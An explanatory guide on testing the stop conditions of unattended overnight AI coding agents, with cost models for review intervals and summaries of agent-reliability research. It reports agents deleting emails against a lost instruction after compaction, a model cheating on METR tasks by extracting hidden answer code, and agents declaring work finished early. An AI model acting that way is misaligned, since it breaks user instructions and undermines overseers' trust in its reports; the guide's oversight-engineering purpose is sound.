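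The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it remained. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Keeping the instruction in the conversation therefore helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

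Trials on a full-sized copy of the inbox, each with a simulated delete command and at least one compaction, would probably have exposed the fault. At a failure rate of 30%, nine such trials have a 96% chance of showing at least one unauthorized deletion. More trials on the small inbox would have added false confidence. Even if the 100 clean results before compaction count as independent, they support a failure rate below 3% only for sessions without compaction, and the rate after compaction was 30%. It would also have been useful to test sending a stop command from the phone while the agent was busy.

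### Testing compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also placed instructions of this kind in long conversations and tested whether various summarizers kept them. The summarizers kept 17% on average. In one set of agent conversations, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but fell as the history grew toward 100,000. Instructions near the end were generally kept more often than those at the start, where an overnight task usually has its conditions.

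Task scores, the usual measure of an agent's performance, can fail to show this loss. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave current coding agents long tasks, including rebuilding an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no wrapping it and no internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, task scores barely changed when the harness compacted more often.

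Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule stated only in the conversation is lost once the conversation is gone. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The test of the rules covered only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing, so the exact rates are uncertain. For the migration, this suggests that the agent will remember to move the login code but forget to ask about the database.

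*CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes recorded runs that succeeded, cuts each one at several points, has a summarizer condense the history before the cut, and lets the same agent continue from the summary. The engineer can use the same method on the recorded migrations, placing the cut shortly before the step that touches the database. The trial passes if the agent asks for approval. The engineer should also read the summary, because the agent may happen to ask even if the summary left out the instruction to do so.

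Lowering the harness's compaction threshold lets a tester check many compactions in one short run. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at a threshold of 160,000 tokens and at most about twice at 380,000. But shorter histories are easier to summarize without losing instructions, so a stop condition is more likely to survive each compaction in such a test than in the real run. At least some trials should use the threshold and length of the real run.

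One remedy is to keep the conditions outside the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message, copy any standing instruction to a separate list, and append that list after every compaction. The list retained over 90% of the instructions, and models then chose the permitted option in 93–96% of two-option test questions, where guessing would have scored 50%. The engineer already knows the migration's conditions, so the harness can simply insert their original text after every compaction. For the database, a rule in code that blocks the command is safer because it doesn't depend on what is in the agent's context.

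### Interruptions during the run

Three other events are absent from ordinary snapshots and easy to stage.

A session's limit may start over when the session is resumed, as the reset of Claude Code's displayed turn counter suggests. The engineer can interrupt a trial after turn 3 of 5, resume it, and see whether it stops after two more turns or after five. If it runs for five more, the script that starts the sessions has to enforce the overall limit.

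Background work can outlast the turn that started it. In one trial, the agent starts a slow test suite in the background and says the task is finished before the suite fails. The harness should wait for the suite's result and not accept the task as finished. In another trial, the suite never returns, and the hard limit should end both the agent and the suite. If only the agent stops, the suite could keep changing files after the engineer believes the run is over.

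The engineer can also test what happens when the judge is unavailable by blocking its network address, first for one check and then for the rest of the run. The work should continue after a brief outage, but during a long one the run should pause and report that it has no verdict. Claude Code clears the goal when the model is unavailable, so a wrapper that treats "no active goal" as success would mark the migration complete because of an outage.

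### States that remain untested

All of these results apply only to the kinds of states that the engineer tested. If the snapshots contain only failing tests, even many clean trials can't show how likely the agent is to look for another access token when its own expires. After each real run, the engineer can save any surprising stop, or failure to stop, as a new snapshot. The list of snapshots improves with use, but it is shortest on the first night, when the engineer knows least about the agent.

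Some states arise only after an agent has run for many hours. Summaries lose more rules as compactions accumulate, so a trial that ends after the first compaction overestimates how well the agent will do in a long overnight run. Files, error messages and half-finished attempts also build up. An engineer can copy such a state from a long run but can't easily invent one.

A change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the harness can invalidate the results, just as Li's measured error rates went out of date when the agent changed. The engineer should pin the versions of both models for the overnight run where the provider allows it, and repeat the tests after any change. Old snapshots are enough to test a new judge, but a new agent also needs new recordings because it makes different mistakes.

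## How much testing a longer unattended run needs

The number of trials needed for the migration's stop condition depends on how much damage a failure would do, how soon somebody would notice it, and how many runs will use the condition.

### Three costs and the losses they prevent

The condition has three costs: building and testing it once, running a check after every turn, and the engineer's time whenever control returns to them. The figures below are invented and value the engineer's time at $100 an hour.

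| Cost | How often | Amount for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing the condition | Once | $1,200 (12 hours) |
| Running the check | Every turn | $1 a night (20 checks at 5 cents) |
| Reviewing the work | Each time control returns | $50 (half an hour) |

Running the check costs far less than testing the stopping condition or reviewing the run, so weakening it to save tokens is rarely worthwhile. Even Evidence-Carrying Termination, which verifies every answer against recorded tool results, added only about a quarter of a cent per run. Testing and review mostly take human time, and doing more of one partly reduces the need for the other. Reviews can be further apart if the condition is well tested, and a poor condition can be tolerated if they are frequent.

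The loss from a premature stop or an overrun usually grows until a person notices, so the engineer can calculate how often to look.

### A simple review interval

Suppose a review costs C, errors arise at a rate of r per hour, and each error costs h for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the engineer reviews the work every T hours, reviews cost C/T per hour. An error is equally likely at any point between two reviews, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total is

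cost per hour = C/T + r·h·T/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + r·h/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C / (r·h)).

With C = $50, r = 0.05 (one error every 20 hours) and h = $100, the best interval is √20, or about 4.5 hours.

| Hours between reviews | Reviews, per hour | Unnoticed errors, per hour | Total per hour |
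|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $2.50 | $52.50 |
| 2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| 4.5 | $11.10 | $11.30 | $22.40 |
| 8 | $6.30 | $20.00 | $26.30 |
| 24 | $2.10 | $60.00 | $62.10 |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. Because T depends on the square root of r, an estimate of r that is wrong by a factor of four also raises the total by only 25%. This helps because r is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate.

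An older formula in computing has the same form. In 1974 John W. Young calculated that a long computation should save its state at intervals of √(2 × time to save × average time between crashes). For the migration, the half hour of review corresponds to the time to save, and the 20 hours between errors to the time between crashes. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, whereas an unnoticed error spoils the work done until the next review, but both lose half an interval of work on average.

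If an agent runs for eight hours overnight without a review, the expected loss is r·h·T²/2 = $160. A review after four hours would halve that loss, so it is worth at most $80. But a review at night costs more than half an hour of pay, and many engineers would rather accept the risk than get up at three in the morning to do one.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that an error costs nothing at first and more with every hour, but deleting production data costs the full amount at once. If a deletion costs $50,000 and happens once in 10,000 hours, it adds an average of $5 an hour whether the engineer reviews the work hourly or weekly. Only a backup, or a safeguard that acts before the command runs, can reduce this loss.

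The formula also assumes that the error rate r is constant. If r quadruples to 0.2 late in the run, the best interval falls to 2.2 hours, so reviews should become more frequent as the run goes on. The engineer can avoid the extra reviews if starting a fresh session at each review brings the rate back down.

Finally, reviewers miss things. If each review catches an existing error with probability q, independently of earlier reviews, the error lasts for T(1/q − 1/2) hours on average, and the best interval becomes

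T = √(C / (r·h·(1/q − 1/2))).

With q = 50%, the engineer should review every 2.6 hours, and the total cost rises from $22 to $39 an hour. Hasty reviews can still be worthwhile if they are cheap enough. A $10 review that catches half of all errors, repeated every 1.2 hours, brings the total down to $17 an hour. But this works only if a later review can catch what an earlier one missed, and an engineer who never opens the session-renewal code will miss a fault there every time.

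### Time horizons as a guide to the error rate

An engineer looking for a published value of r will soon come across time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organization METR, defines a time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve of success against length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

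METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is much shorter, at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to a secondary source, Blockchain.News's *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. The gap matters because few engineers would leave an agent alone overnight with even odds of success.

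METR says that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can safely work alone for 16 hours, because the hours measure how long a human would take, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that code can check, and the human experts who set the times had little prior context. The migration, by contrast, involves an existing code base with conventions and exceptions that nobody has written down.

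More importantly, METR measures whether an agent completes the task rather than whether it stops when it should. An agent that can't finish a 16-hour task but stops and says so fails METR's test, even though it would pass the engineer's. Another agent may finish the task and then keep editing. The engineer can't learn from either result how often the agent hands back control when it should.

Individual tasks can also differ greatly from the average. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few repeated trials on a similar module are therefore more informative about a particular migration than the average is.

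In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
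|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. For an unattended run, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because an agent that exploits its tests can cause a false accept. Long tasks are also scarce. METR reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take a human eight hours or more.

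### Is the error rate constant?

The review interval formula uses one r for the whole run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the same assumption about METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then halves with each additional half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t / half-life).

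Under this model, an r of 0.05 per hour of human work corresponds to a half-life of about 14 hours. If the agent does four hours of human work in one hour, its rate per clock hour is 0.2, and the best review interval is 2.2 hours instead of 4.5. This is only a rough way to choose a starting value, because failing a task is not the same as making an error that goes unnoticed.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

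S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The figures for Mythos also fit a k below 1. With a constant rate and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be 5.2 hours, well above the reported 3 hours 6 minutes.

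If the failure rate fell during a long run, an agent that had got through the first hours would be less likely to fail in each later one. But Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that Hamilton's curves can't establish that the rate falls, because they compare different tasks and don't show how the rate changes within a single task.

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.01 per hour on easy tasks and 0.2 per hour on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. Across all tasks, the apparent failure rate is 0.105 per hour at the start. By ten hours, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones and the apparent rate is 0.035. The apparent rate has fallen by two thirds, although the rate on each task has stayed the same.

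Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at two-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding once at four-hour tasks. If the rate rises during a task, two successes at two hours are as likely as one success at some length below four hours. In general,

P(two successes at length t) = S(2^(1/k) · t).

When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling rate. The intervals pointed to a rising rate for all five frontier models in METR's older data. The newer data were less clear. They pointed to a rising rate for three of five frontier models when Zhao compared runs from different batches, but for none of ten when he used only tasks that METR had timed with human experts.

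These results assume that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. METR's data can't test the second assumption. A k above 1 might also mean that long tasks are harder than their human times suggest. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though he checked the proofs himself. The analysis gives better reason not to rely on a falling rate than to conclude that the rate rises.

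Studies that measure accuracy within a run don't settle the question either. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models synthetic tasks with up to 32 dependent steps. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising error rate. But agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so accuracy would fall even if agents made new mistakes at a constant rate. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

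Mittal's results are more useful as a warning that short trials can miss failures that appear in longer ones. On a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. However, the ten-model average on those longer tasks was 50.5%, well above the roughly 34% that the same calculation predicts. The average was 52.1% on very long tasks, so the decline seems to level off.

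The pattern may differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a role-play in which models had to keep waiting without eating, which is closer to obeying a stop condition than to completing a task. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three simulated minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B's failures peaked early and again after minute 14.

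Given this disagreement, the engineer should count errors per hour separately for the early and late parts of the recorded migrations. If the late rate is higher, the engineer should use it to set the review interval. If it is lower, the engineer should still be cautious, because the runs that lasted longest may have had the easiest modules.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

Most agent runs are still far shorter than a night. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures predate many current models. They also measure single turns, so a goal that runs for 20 turns overnight would appear as 20 separate entries.

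Anthropic reported that the average number of interventions per session among its own staff also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. With an average of 3.3 interventions, a typical session still wasn't unattended.

OpenAI's more recent data support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's researchers involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI doesn't report how many interventions rescued a failing run and how many only changed the request. Still, a team can't infer from an agent's success on such tasks that it would have succeeded alone.

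By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days) for every day a person worked. If every 4.5 hours of agent work needed a half-hour review, a researcher would spend 2.8 hours a day reviewing. In the formula, a reviewer is always free when a review is due, but that may not be true when each person has several agents.

### What happens to review when agents produce more

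*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical director set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging). By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled.

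The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at around 50%. Over the same period, AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully, so an engineer at such a company can't rely on review to catch every error.

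He and colleagues also found that, after allowing for author, month and size, changes labeled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The interval formula leaves out the cost of waiting for review. If the agent keeps building on its work during a wait of W hours, the extra cost is r·h·W per hour. With the migration's figures, a ten-hour wait adds $50 an hour, more than twice the total cost at the best interval. Pausing the agent until someone is free to review removes this extra cost, but reviewing more often doesn't.

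Less human review did not visibly lower quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and authors were not disproportionately likely to submit fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, so its experience may be unusual.

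A broader sample gave more mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public records from 224 organizations and found that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The people who hand over the most work may therefore have the smallest share of it reviewed, and they have the most to gain from testing their stop conditions.

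### When testing pays for itself

Suppose testing costs K and lets the engineer lower the probability of failure per run by Δp. If each failure costs L and the condition serves N runs, testing pays when

N × Δp × L > K.

If testing for the migration costs $1,200 and reduces failures from 10% to 2% of runs, and each failure costs $500, then testing saves an average of $40 per run and pays for itself after 30 runs. If each failure costs $5,000, testing pays for itself after three runs.

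For a single night's run with a $500 loss, the same improvement is worth $40, or 24 minutes of the engineer's time. That is enough for a few trials with fixed replies, which can reveal that the hard limit doesn't work, but not for labeling 160 snapshots. Spotify's coding agents, by contrast, ran in thousands of sessions. Over 1,000 runs, reducing the chance of that loss by one percentage point would be worth $5,000.

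Δp, the reduction in the failure rate, depends on what the engineer does with the results. A trial that exposes a fault lowers the failure rate only if someone repairs the fault or decides not to leave the agent alone. A trial that finds no fault doesn't change the failure rate, but it gives the engineer better grounds for accepting the risk. The first few trials are usually the most useful because they catch the common faults, while later ones mainly narrow the uncertainty.

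### Ten times the loss, ten times the trials

A failure can do more damage in a longer run because the agent has more time to waste money or build on a mistake. The expected loss per run is the failure rate times the loss from a failure, so if that loss rises tenfold, the failure rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected loss the same.

Demonstrating the lower rate takes about ten times as many clean trials, because the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The table keeps the expected loss at $10 per run and assumes that each independent snapshot takes five minutes to collect and label.

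| Loss per failure | Failure rate needed | Clean trials needed | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| $1,000 | 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

At $100 an hour, the testing in the last row would cost $25,000 in labor, more than the failure it is meant to prevent. That makes sense only if the condition will be used for many runs. If every trial had to be a full night's run, one agent would need more than eight years to finish them. Running trials in parallel would take less time but cost just as much. Even METR, which has already built its tasks and software, typically needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model on about 1,000 runs.

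Testing single checks is harder still, because a longer run also contains more of them. To keep the risk of stopping early at 5% over 20 independent checks, each check can have a false accept rate of at most 0.26%, and demonstrating that rate takes about 1,170 trials without a false accept. Keeping the same risk over 200 checks takes about 11,700 trials. If the loss per failure also rises tenfold, the acceptable risk falls to 0.5% and the number of trials rises to about 120,000. Fewer trials would be enough if errors repeat from turn to turn, but an engineer can't know in advance how many fewer.

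### Reducing the loss instead

Reducing the loss from a failure is usually cheaper than proving that failures are rare. If an agent could delete production data worth $50,000, keeping the expected loss to $50 would require a failure rate of no more than 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean trials to show. If the agent instead works on a copy of the database that takes $500 of labor to replace, the same expected loss allows a failure rate of 10%, which takes only 29 clean trials to show. This holds only if someone reviews the copy before it replaces the original.

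A hard limit reduces the loss from an overrun. Suppose the agent spends $25 an hour on tokens and its completion check never passes. Left running from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, it would spend $1,550. An eight-hour cap, enforced in code, would keep that to $200.

Token use varies widely, so the engineer should base the cap on their own bills. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer for all of April. A cap that is too low cuts off runs that would have finished.

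Intermediate checks shorten the time an error goes unnoticed. If the harness runs the tests after every turn and they catch four out of five errors almost immediately, the rate of errors left for a person to find falls from 0.05 to 0.01 per hour. The best review interval then grows from 4.5 to 10 hours, so the migration can run through the night without a review. Reducing the effort each review takes would shorten the best interval, since a lower C calls for more frequent reviews.

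The checks must run on work that the agent can still undo. If the harness saves the code after each accepted stage, a check that fails overnight means losing only the work since the last save. Without these saves, the agent may spend the rest of the night trying to repair code it no longer understands, or the engineer may have to discard the whole run.

Errors that pass the automated checks are probably also harder for a person to see. The morning review should therefore concentrate on what the tests don't cover, such as whether existing sessions still work after the migration, and may take longer than half an hour. If it takes an hour, C doubles and the best interval becomes about 14 hours, but only if the engineer spends that hour reading the changes.
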